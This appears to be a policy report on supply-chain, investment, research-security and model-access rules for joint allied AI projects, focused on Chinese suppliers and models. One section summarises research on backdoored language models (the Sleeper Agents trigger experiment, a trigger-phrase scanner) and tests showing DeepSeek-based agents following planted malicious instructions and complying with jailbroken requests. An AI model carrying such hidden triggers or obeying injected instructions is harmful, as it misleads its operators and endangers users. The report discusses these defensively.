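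At the end of November the governments gave up the power to designate countries. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026), citing Politico, attributes the retreat to fear of economic retaliation from Beijing. The EU could still list individual companies, and according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), Huawei is likely to remain exposed. But the original concern was Chinese law, which applies to every Chinese supplier. If officials have to build a case against each company, a new supplier could install a lot of equipment before they finish.

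### Would AI data centres repeat the problem?

Even though the Five Eyes share intelligence, three years and nine months passed between Australia's exclusion of Huawei and Canada's. A larger group that shares less intelligence should expect to take longer. But the members of a joint AI project can tolerate less disagreement than mobile operators could. A Huawei mast in Madrid does little harm to a network in Sydney, whereas one compromised machine could expose a shared model.

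Data centres also depend on software updates for their chips, network switches, and power and cooling equipment. Unlike mobile networks, which must stay connected to millions of strangers, data centres can isolate the machines that hold the weights, as in the SL5 draft, and staff can test each update before carrying it in. It would then be much harder for malicious code to send anything out, though it could still damage the machines or shut them down.

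Governments would struggle, as Germany did, to decide which parts are critical. Excluding a risky supplier only from the AI chips would cost little, since the leading chips are already American. But cooling pumps and electrical transformers can also stop a training run, and governments may recognise that risk only later, as German officials did with base stations. The same problem arises in several places at once, with Chinese parts, money and models.

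American sanctions could again change which equipment is safe. If the United States cut off a supplier's access to chips or software, an allied data centre might come to depend on redesigned parts that no inspector had studied. The project's members would need to stock spare parts and qualify a second supplier in advance.

The members of a new AI facility, which has no equipment to remove yet, would save most by agreeing on supplier rules before buying anything. Britain's operators paid to remove equipment that the government had allowed them to install, whereas Japan's could choose other suppliers from the start. The members could avoid arguing over each company by adopting a test like Australia's, which applies to any supplier that may have to obey a foreign government's secret orders. China might still retaliate, and a member that sold a lot to China would have more to lose. Some American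 suppliers could also fail a strictly worded test.

The members should also decide in advance who pays if they later reject a supplier. British and Canadian operators paid to replace their equipment themselves, while Congress reimbursed small American operators. A common fund would give a member with a lot of risky equipment less reason to insist that it was safe.

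## How exposed are allied AI programmes to Chinese suppliers, investors and models?

An allied data centre that buys nothing from Huawei could still contain a lot of Chinese equipment. Chinese firms make most of the world's optical links and inverters, and parts for many of its transformers. AI projects can also have Chinese investors or use Chinese models. Plenty of public evidence shows this dependence, but very little shows that anyone has exploited it to attack an AI data centre.

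### Inside the data centre

AI chips are the part of a data centre that depends least on Chinese suppliers. American companies design the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. A tampered chip could leak encryption keys or corrupt a training run, but nobody has publicly shown that China has tampered with an AI chip in this way.

Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors temperature and power and keeps working when the main machine is off. Someone who controls it can usually control the server. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that 70% of these controller chips come from one Taiwanese company, ASPEED. They expect Chinese intelligence to target ASPEED, but the heavily redacted public version of their report gives no example of a successful attack.

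In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny implants on motherboards that subcontractors in China made for Supermicro, an American server company. Supermicro and the alleged victims firmly denied it, as CSIS's *China’s Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains* acknowledges, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Attacks through ordinary flaws are better documented. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a management-controller flaw to its list of those hackers were exploiting, the first of its kind on the list. AMI, an American company, wrote the faulty software, so a ban on Chinese parts would not have prevented the flaw.

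Allies depend on China most for optical transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back at each end of a fibre. One cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500 of them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026) reports that Chinese companies supply almost two-thirds of the world's transceivers, and that two of them, Innolight and Eoptolink, have over 60% of the market for the fastest kinds.

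American officials fear that these modules could steal data, install malware or disrupt a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*. No public case supports this fear, and Schuman (2026) found consultants divided over how seriously to take it. In a sealed enclave like the one in the SL5 draft, a module that copied data would have nowhere to send it. Sabotage is more plausible there, because a hidden timer could stop a training run by making thousands of modules fail together. Links that leave the building need more caution and strong encryption at both ends.

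The most alarming claims concern power equipment. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses, and many connect to the internet. China has about 80% of the world's inverter manufacturing capacity, and South Korea gets more than 90% of its inverters from Chinese suppliers, according to the IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). In May 2025 Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that American officials had found unexplained communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of the two said that some batteries contained undocumented cellular radios. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025).

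American national laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters and found two that communicated in ways their documents didn't describe, but judged both cases unintentional, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). This weakens the original story but doesn't settle the matter, because 30 devices are a tiny sample and later updates could change them, as with Huawei's equipment. DW quotes an estimate that control of about 10 gigawatts of solar capacity could seriously disrupt Europe's grid, where Chinese firms have supplied hardware for more than 220 gigawatts. It also reports no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

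The evidence on transformers is weaker still. Harris and Harris assert that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained back-door electronics, but their linked source is a television network's news story, and no American agency has published proof. Dependence on Chinese equipment is easier to document. Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* reports that xAI used Chinese components to solve a power-supply problem as it raced to catch up with its rivals. Cooling systems use industrial controllers from a wider range of countries, but IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that attackers could tamper with cooling equipment or cables before installation.

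A project that rents data-centre space also faces risks from others in the building. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point out that American and Chinese companies are competing for scarce space in Southeast Asia and can end up in the same facility. A tenant or maintenance contractor could then plant a spying device or swap a part without hacking anything. A joint project could avoid this by having its own building, which the weight enclave would require anyway.

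### What an investor can learn

Someone who owns a few shares in a listed AI company learns little more than the public does. A director sees far more, including plans for new models, security failures and the names of key staff. A board observer usually gets the same papers but has no vote. A large investor may also question a private company's engineers before investing, and some answers could reveal algorithmic secrets. Lenders can demand financial accounts and inspections, and if the borrower defaults they may be able to seize the computers pledged as collateral.

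Investors do not normally get access to a model's weights. But a 3% shareholder with a board seat may learn more than a passive shareholder with 15%, so the rights attached to a stake matter more than its size. National investment screening laws reflect this to different degrees.

| Jurisdiction | When the government can step in | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Any deal that gives a foreigner control, and smaller stakes in sensitive businesses that bring a board or observer seat, secret technical information or a say in decisions | Qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand escape some of the rules, but Japanese and South Korean ones don't |
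| Britain | Buyers must give notice above 25% in listed fields, including some AI work; ministers can call in smaller stakes that bring material influence | Covers British buyers too |
| Canada | Foreign investments of any size, on security grounds | A 2024 law provides for advance notice of some minority stakes |
| Japan | Foreign buyers must give notice from 1% of a listed company in a designated sector | Investors who stay off the board and away from secret technology can be exempt, but since 2025 not if they must collect information for a foreign government |
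| European Union | Each member state decides | In December 2025 negotiators agreed that every member must screen sensitive fields, including AI |

Suppose a Chinese fund wants 10% of a private AI company and a seat on its board. In Japan, it would need to give notice first if the company worked in a designated sector. In Britain, it might not have to notify anyone, though ministers could still intervene. In the United States, the rules would depend on whether the company counted as sensitive. The end of 4E091, the export classification for model weights, probably made that less likely for a company whose main secret is a model.

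Ordinary loans mostly fall outside the American rules unless they give the lender rights like a shareholder's. A joint project would therefore need its own disclosure rule covering lenders as well as owners. Otherwise, an investor rejected by one member could buy into a contractor in another.

### How G42 changed sides

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. It used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American officials worried that technology sold to G42 might reach China, and in January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting trade with the company.

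G42 had already begun to cut its ties to China. In December 2023 its chief executive told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides, and by February 2024 its investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a security agreement that they had worked out with the US and UAE governments.

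By November 2025 Microsoft had shipped the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips to data centres it controlled in the Emirates, and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. That month, after Washington had watched the arrangement for more than a year and a half, the Commerce Department also authorised G42 itself to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips or their equivalent.

Smith's board seat gave Microsoft, an American company, the kind of inside view that screening laws try to deny to Chinese investors. This probably gave more assurance than a written promise, although Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the deal's success. The break with China may have been less complete than it looked. According to press reports, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon chairs, took over the fund that had held the Chinese stakes. Selling shares and removing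 equipment also can't recover any know-how already passed to China.

Middle powers would find the G42 deal hard to copy. The company gave up its Chinese suppliers to get American chips, and a partnership without an equally scarce product would have less to offer others in the same position.

### Chinese services and Chinese weights

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. It stored users' data in China, where the authorities can demand access. Italy's privacy regulator blocked it within days, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices soon afterwards. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after its regulator found that the app had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores.

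Those decisions were mainly about where the data went. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's published weights and runs them on an isolated computer sends nothing to China. When the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025, it left out open models that run locally and don't contact the company. The American defence law of December 2025 went further and required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems altogether.

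There is a case for that caution because, although a weights file can't contact anyone by itself, a model can be trained to misbehave under particular conditions. In a 2024 experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. An ally that fine-tuned a Chinese model for its own use could therefore leave hidden behaviour in place.

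Tests of Chinese models have found weak safeguards, but no proven sabotage. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek models on its own computers and reported the results in September 2025. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. When testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

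The security company CrowdStrike came closer to finding hidden behaviour. In November 2025 it reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than a deliberate trap, but a bank or ministry that used the code would be at risk in either case.

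In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks inside a model for signs of a planted trigger phrase. It worked on test models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models, and it can miss subtler triggers. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that a model is safe.

Many countries use Chinese models. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, the most downloaded model family on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The Japanese company ABEJA used Qwen for a Japanese-language model under a programme supported by Japan's trade ministry. South Korea was stricter. In January 2026 it dropped Naver from its contest to build a national model because Naver had used a component of Qwen. It objected that the model wasn't independent enough, not that Qwen was dangerous.

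RUSI warns that when Washington cuts off foreign users of American models, it gives other countries a reason to choose open ones. A sensible rule for a joint project would depend on what the model is used for. Qwen could translate public documents on an isolated machine with little risk, but it shouldn't write the software that protects another model's weights.

### Could partners agree on one standard?

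The existing rules conflict. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted new foreign-made inverters, and in August it narrowed the rule to those that connect to both the grid and a communications network. The rule is based on where the factory is, so a German inverter needs special approval just as a Chinese one does (Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026)). The EU instead denies its funding to projects that use inverters from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. CSIS also notes that Chinese parts can escape rules about origin if final assembly takes place in another country.

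Washington hasn't been strict about Chinese equipment at home either. Early in 2026 it shelved planned limits on such equipment in American data centres to protect a trade truce with Beijing, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026). In August Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese transceivers, but the final equipment rule in September left them out (Kwon, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, 2026). American officials would struggle to insist that allies remove parts that American companies are still buying.

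Members also differ in how much they sell to China, which buys roughly a third of Australia's goods exports, about a fifth of South Korea's and only about 4% of Canada's. But Australia excluded Huawei long before Canada did, so a country that depends on Chinese customers can still choose a strict rule.

Critics argue that strict rules would slow construction and shut out useful partners. Benich, Stewart and Krejsa make the case for American power equipment in *Electrotech Moneyball*, but warn that a blanket ban could hold back the construction it was meant to protect. A similar ban in a joint project might exclude Singapore because of Qwen, and many South Korean sites because of their inverters.

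Some Chinese parts are easier to replace than others. IEA figures suggest that using non-Chinese inverters would add about $13 million to the cost of a one-gigawatt solar farm in the EU, on a total of about $760 million. Transceivers are much harder to replace. Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026) quotes its analyst Neil Shah, who doubts that Western makers could match the two largest Chinese suppliers' volume within one to two years. A project that waited that long might miss a whole generation of models.

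Supporters of strict rules reply that partial measures leave gaps. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from mine to installation. No alliance could do that soon, if ever. But the G42 case suggests that a strict rule can win over a partner instead of excluding it, if the reward is large enough.

Benich and colleagues propose sorting components by how much harm they could do. They want the most important connected parts kept under tight domestic control, a middle group supplied by trusted allies, and simple hardware bought from anywhere in the world. Allies could adapt this by treating one another's factories as domestic. The strictest rule would then cover anything that runs software and connects to the protected machines or their power supply, while a steel rack or a passive solar panel could come from anywhere.

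Members that trade heavily with China could accept such a list more easily than a general ban, because most of their purchases would still be allowed. They might still face retaliation. The day after news of the possible transceiver ban broke in August, Beijing announced new checks on drone exports to the United States. It also barred an American testing company from China for working with the FCC. Members with the most to lose would probably want a promise of help from the others before signing.

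## What do research security rules do to joint AI research?

The members of a joint AI project have to agree on whom their researchers may work with, as well as on suppliers. Research security rules are meant to stop foreign states from acquiring sensitive knowledge through funding, staff or partnerships in open research. Most are conditions on public grants to universities, so they hardly affect companies that fund their own research. But allied governments would probably begin a partnership with publicly funded research, and each would attach its own conditions.

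Governments use five main kinds of rule:

- **Disclosure.** Researchers tell the funder about their foreign jobs, grants and other support.
- **Talent-programme bans.** Some states, most famously China through its Thousand Talents Plan, pay researchers abroad to take a second post or bring their knowledge home. A funder may refuse anyone who takes part.
- **Lists of institutions.** A funder refuses to support work with anyone at a named university or laboratory.
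- **Visa vetting.** Officials check foreign researchers before they start work in a sensitive subject.
- **Limits on participation.** A funding programme excludes organisations from certain countries.

These rules apply in addition to security clearances and deemed-export rules.

### The United States

In January 2021, Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which required federal agencies to standardise their disclosure rules and universities with large federal research budgets to run a research security programme. The White House science office later set out what these universities must certify (OSTP, 2024). The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added annual training. It also requires researchers to certify each year that they don't belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme, according to Drexel University's *NSPM-33 and CHIPS and Science Act Implementation Status*.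 Agencies may also impose conditions on researchers for past participation in such a programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies*.

The Pentagon has gone further than most agencies. In March 2026 it began checking researchers' ties against 13 federal lists instead of four. According to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, the Pentagon won't fund research done with a listed organisation, and it requires safeguards if a key researcher has published with someone who works at one. But it shortened the period it examines from ten years to five.

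One of the 13 lists, the Section 1286 list, names foreign institutions that the Pentagon links to the misuse of American research. In July 2026 it grew to 130 names, including Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's best civilian universities, according to the research firm Kharon. The Pentagon also ordered 30 American universities to audit their ties to listed institutions and report by 31 August. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that by October universities were cutting foreign ties in response.

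Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the defence law of December 2025. The act would have stopped all federal agencies from funding researchers who work with "hostile foreign entities". The AAU, an association of leading universities, had argued that the bill's broad definitions would force universities to drop many foreign partners.

Seven months later the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of computer science, adopted part of the idea without a new law. In a letter of 8 July it announced that from the 2027 fiscal year it would ban the researchers it funds from working with organisations on US government restricted lists (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). Until then it had considered such cases one by one. NSF has since dropped some of its other controversial proposals, but *Research Groups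 Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that research groups were still pressing it to change the security rules in early December.

### Canada, Britain, the EU, Japan and Australia

Canada's policy, in force since 1 May 2024, combines a list of subjects with a list of institutions. If a grant application aims to advance a sensitive technology, nobody on the team may currently work for a listed institution or receive support from one. The Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research Areas* includes machine learning, language processing, computer vision and AI chips. When it was first published, the list of institutions had about 90 from China, 11 from Iran and six from Russia, according to The Peak's *Feds list over 100 foreign institutions deemed security risks for tech research*.

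Britain relies more on judgement and has no public list of forbidden universities. In *Trusted research and innovation*, UKRI, the main public funder, says it expects universities to check their partners and obey export, investment and vetting law. Universities can ask a government team for advice. That team has had more than 500 cases since March 2022, with AI among the most common subjects, and has 13 advisers for over 155 institutions (UK government, *Research Collaboration Advice Team*, 2026).

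Britain also vets people through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which requires many foreign students and researchers to get a certificate before they work in certain technical subjects. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are exempt, according to guidance from the University of Warwick. The University of Bath warns its staff that others need a new certificate if they change jobs or their project changes. The scheme therefore hardly affects allied citizens, but it can delay an Indian citizen who works at an allied laboratory, even if they are a permanent resident of Canada. Dabboor (2026), in *Newsline Research Security*, cites ATAS delays as an example of how fragmented rules create new risks.

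In May 2024 EU governments adopted a non-binding recommendation that member states assess the risks of international research projects and advise universities. It doesn't name countries. The EU's own research programme, Horizon Europe, is stricter. In 2023 it excluded Chinese organisations from most close-to-market projects, and from 2026 it also excludes them from research on digital technology, health and civil security, according to Science|Business' *Here's how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026). The Next Web reports that Chinese organisations can still join some projects as partners if they bring their own funding.

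Since 2021, Japan has required applicants for public research money to disclose foreign posts and funding. In December 2024 its education ministry announced that universities would start assessing security risks in selected programmes. Australia has had foreign-interference guidelines for universities since 2019, and a minister refused five research grants on security grounds in 2020. Australian public universities must notify the government of agreements with foreign universities that are not independent of their governments, and the foreign minister can cancel those agreements. Since 2024 Australia has been able to refuse a visa if it sees an unreasonable risk that the applicant will pass on critical technology.

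### A paper with a co-author at Beihang

Suppose researchers in Toronto, Edinburgh and Kyoto are developing a new way to train language models. A public funder in each country pays for that country's team. A specialist at Beihang University, a Beijing institution with close ties to China's military, helps with the experiments and expects to be an author of the paper.

Canada's rules cause the most trouble. Beihang is on Canada's list of institutions, and the project advances a listed technology. Everyone with a named role in the Canadian application, including British and Japanese collaborators, has to attest that they have no current tie to a listed institution. Leaving the specialist's name off the application wouldn't help, because the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* treats publication as part of the funded research. Naming a Beihang co-author could therefore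 breach the policy, and the funder could stop the grant, demand its money back or bar the researcher from future funding.

UKRI would expect Edinburgh to investigate Beihang and decide whether the risk was acceptable. The specialist would need an ATAS certificate only if they came to work in Britain. Kyoto's researchers would disclose their own foreign ties. Beihang is on a Japanese list of foreign organisations with suspected links to weapons programmes, so Kyoto would have to check whether it needed an export licence before sending unpublished technology there.

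Even if Edinburgh and Kyoto approved the collaboration, they would have to drop either the specialist or the Canadians. Keeping the specialist out of the Toronto laboratory wouldn't be enough, because all three groups are writing one paper.

If the specialist had finished their share of the work before joining Beihang, the team could still credit them. Canada also allows very large research consortia to list members from named institutions as authors if those members had no direct part in the funded project. The policy would not cover a team that only used AI to sort social science data.

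An American partner with Pentagon money would bring different definitions as well as different lists.

| Team member's tie | Canada's policy | The Pentagon's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Works at Beihang now | Barred from the funded research | Barred |
| Is a doctoral student doing research at Beihang | Barred | Doesn't count as an affiliation, though the ban on working with Beihang may still apply |
| Left a job at Beihang two years ago | Allowed | Probably needs safeguards |
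| Once wrote an unrelated paper with someone at Beihang | Allowed | Probably needs safeguards if recent |
| Works at a university that only the Pentagon lists | Allowed, though Canada encourages further checks | Barred |

### The case for the rules

China's military has systematically used foreign universities. In *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that the People's Liberation Army had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007 and found that some had hidden their military affiliation. In January 2023, the Globe and Mail reported that researchers at 50 Canadian universities had published papers with China's National University of Defense Technology since 2005. Canada announced its tougher approach two weeks later.

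American evidence supports the same conclusion. In an investigation of Pentagon-funded research, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party counted about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 in which researchers worked with Chinese organisations. More than 700 of these involved organisations linked to China's defence sector. Kharon found that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University worked on hypersonic weapons while keeping research ties with American universities and companies.

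A joint paper shows that researchers worked together, though, and anyone in Beijing can read it. Critics conclude that the rules do little to protect work that researchers will soon publish. Supporters reply that a collaborator also learns what the paper leaves out, such as which experiments failed and how to set up the equipment. This argument is fairly strong for AI, where such details are a large part of the algorithmic secrets that companies try to protect, but weaker for university projects that already publish their code and data.

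The rules also leave large gaps. A grant condition would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who took his files from Google. DeepSeek's staff also needed foreign laboratories less than one might expect. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote the company's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China.

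### What the China Initiative did

The harshest enforcement began in November 2018, when the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. MIT Technology Review built a database from court records and the department's announcements, and by December 2021 it had found 77 cases, only 19 of which included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors had charged 148 people, almost 90% of them of Chinese heritage. They had convicted about a quarter of all defendants, a share that somewhat understates their success because some defendants were awaiting trial or living abroad.

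Many of the academic cases were about disclosure. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a Chinese post from NASA. The jury couldn't agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Four months later, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT. They did win a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, for tax offences and for lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan. His case shows that enforcing disclosure rules sometimes uncovers serious misconduct, but prosecutors didn't charge him with passing on secrets.

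The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its review, found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute but accepted that the programme had given people good reason to think there was.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, ran a quieter campaign that led to more people losing their jobs. According to a 2023 investigation by the journal Science, NIH had questioned universities about 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and 103 had lost their positions. Some had broken clear rules, but universities had a strong reason to dismiss people quickly because NIH could withhold money from the whole institution.

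### Fear, output and departures

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023, PNAS) analysed a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted from December 2021 to March 2022. Of the respondents, 72% didn't feel safe as researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. An Asian American scholars' group ran the survey in the last months of the China Initiative, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Many of those who had thought about leaving may also not leave.

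*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the NIH investigations began, scientists who had collaborated with China became less productive than those who had collaborated with other countries, and the gap was wider after accounting for citations. The comparison is sensible, but the pandemic also disrupted work with China in 2020 and 2021.

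Using CVs and publication records, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found in *Building a Wall Around Science* that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. Anti-Chinese sentiment also appeared to reduce the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%. Many of the students the United States lost went to other English-speaking countries instead, so Britain, Canada and Australia may have gained some of them. American rules could then make it harder for these allies to include their new researchers in joint projects.

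Research security rules matter unusually much in AI because so many of its best researchers come from China. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of these researchers, 47% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019, while 18% had earned theirs in the United States. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States. The sample includes only people who publish, so it misses many engineers at companies that keep their methods secret.

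The feared exodus from American AI hasn't happened so far. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one. But these researchers had established careers, and a student choosing where to do a doctorate has less to lose by going elsewhere. The White House seems to have noticed the problem. In its August 2026 science strategy, it promised to attract and keep "top-tier global talent", whereas in its security strategy a year earlier it had complained that such talent undercut American workers (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*).

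Canada has tried to avoid singling people out with a policy that ignores past ties and applies to institutions, whatever a researcher's ethnicity. Officials still worried about a chilling effect on ethnic communities, according to internal documents described in an article that FIPA, a Canadian privacy group, has republished. The early figures are reassuring but limited. In Canada's main programme for research partnerships with companies, the success rate of applicants from visible minorities rose from 59% to 70% between the first two reporting periods. However, that category covers far more than Chinese Canadians, and the figures come from an older security policy and leave out people who were afraid to apply.

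### Do differing lists do more harm than any one rule?

Canada has published the best figures on how often security reviews stop projects, and refusals are rare. The government's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* covers 1,140 applications for research partnerships in 2023–24. Funders sent 24 for a national security review and refused four, or about one in 285 of all applications. Delay was more common. Reviews take ten weeks, and in the main programme the funder met its deadline for only 14% of applications that needed one, compared with 74% of those that didn't.

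Nobody has measured how many joint projects fail because allies' lists differ. A Canadian expert panel found that even differences within Canada burden researchers and weaken the rules, according to Research Money's *Canada’s approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence*. Differences between countries should be worse, because a joint team has to satisfy every funder. If Canada and the United States each listed 90 Chinese institutions and 60 were on both lists, the team would have to avoid 120. It would also have to keep checking for changes. A partnership with Fudan was acceptable under the Pentagon's list in June 2026 but not in August.

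Still, the strictest rule accounts for most of the exclusion. If Britain and Japan copied Canada's list, the Beihang specialist would be excluded anyway, though the team would have known sooner. Differing lists mainly cause delay and uncertainty, while a single broad rule like NSF's planned ban excludes people and partners. Harmonising the lists could also exclude more people, since the easiest way to do it is for everyone to adopt the longest list.

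Allies could get much of the benefit of a common list without adopting one. They could agree on what counts as an affiliation and how many years to look back, and accept one another's checks on the same person. They could also promise that a new listing won't disrupt a grant already under way. Canada comes close to that promise, because it checks attestations against the list in force when the team applied.

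Another way is to have one funder. Canada and Britain take part in Horizon Europe, and Japan finished negotiating its entry in December 2025, so the three teams could apply together under one set of EU rules. But their own countries' export and visa laws would still apply, and an American partner would normally need its own funding, subject to the Pentagon's or NSF's conditions.

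## Who decided which allies could use the strongest US models in 2026?

Research funders publish their rules, but allies that wanted to use the strongest American models in 2026 had to follow company announcements, government letters and private requests, and the access rules changed several times in seven months. Anthropic chose the first users. The Commerce Department then barred all foreigners from using the models for part of June, and in September the White House tried to make British testers wait until American testers had finished.

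| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners get Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations may join them | Anthropic, after talks with the US government |
| 2 June | The US government gets a voluntary first look at new models | President Trump |
| 12 June | No foreign national may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Commerce Department |
| 12 June | All customers lose both models | Anthropic |
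| 26 June | More than 100 US institutions may use Mythos 5 again | Commerce Department |
| 30 June | The export controls end, and Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day | Commerce Department |
| 1 September | Only US organisations get Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government |
| By 24 September | OpenAI and Anthropic should keep new models from AISI until US tests are done | White House, by request |
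| By 11 October | The companies may share models with AISI before release again | White House, according to press reports |

### Anthropic chose the first users

In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use its Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. The company feared that models this capable would lead to many more cyberattacks, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. Fortune (2026) names nine of the companies, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. AISI also had access from the launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

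European Union agencies waited almost two months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. CPO Magazine describes weeks of concern that Europe was falling behind, while selected American and British organisations already had the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get it. Anthropic announced the wider group the next day without naming its members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA.

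Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Belonging to an allied country wasn't one of the stated criteria. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting, so some had probably barely begun when the Commerce Department intervened ten days later.

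### The White House asked to see new models first

On the day that Anthropic widened Glasswing, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells officials to set up a system with three parts:

- The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities.
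- A developer can volunteer to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
- The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The order doesn't mention allies. One section states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the system "voluntary in form", but describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

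According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May would have allowed a preview of up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Even 30 days is long compared with the time between releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days apart. If developers released models at that rate and always granted the full 30 days, the US government would have a newer model than any ally for more than a third of the time.

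### The Commerce Department shut out every foreigner

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

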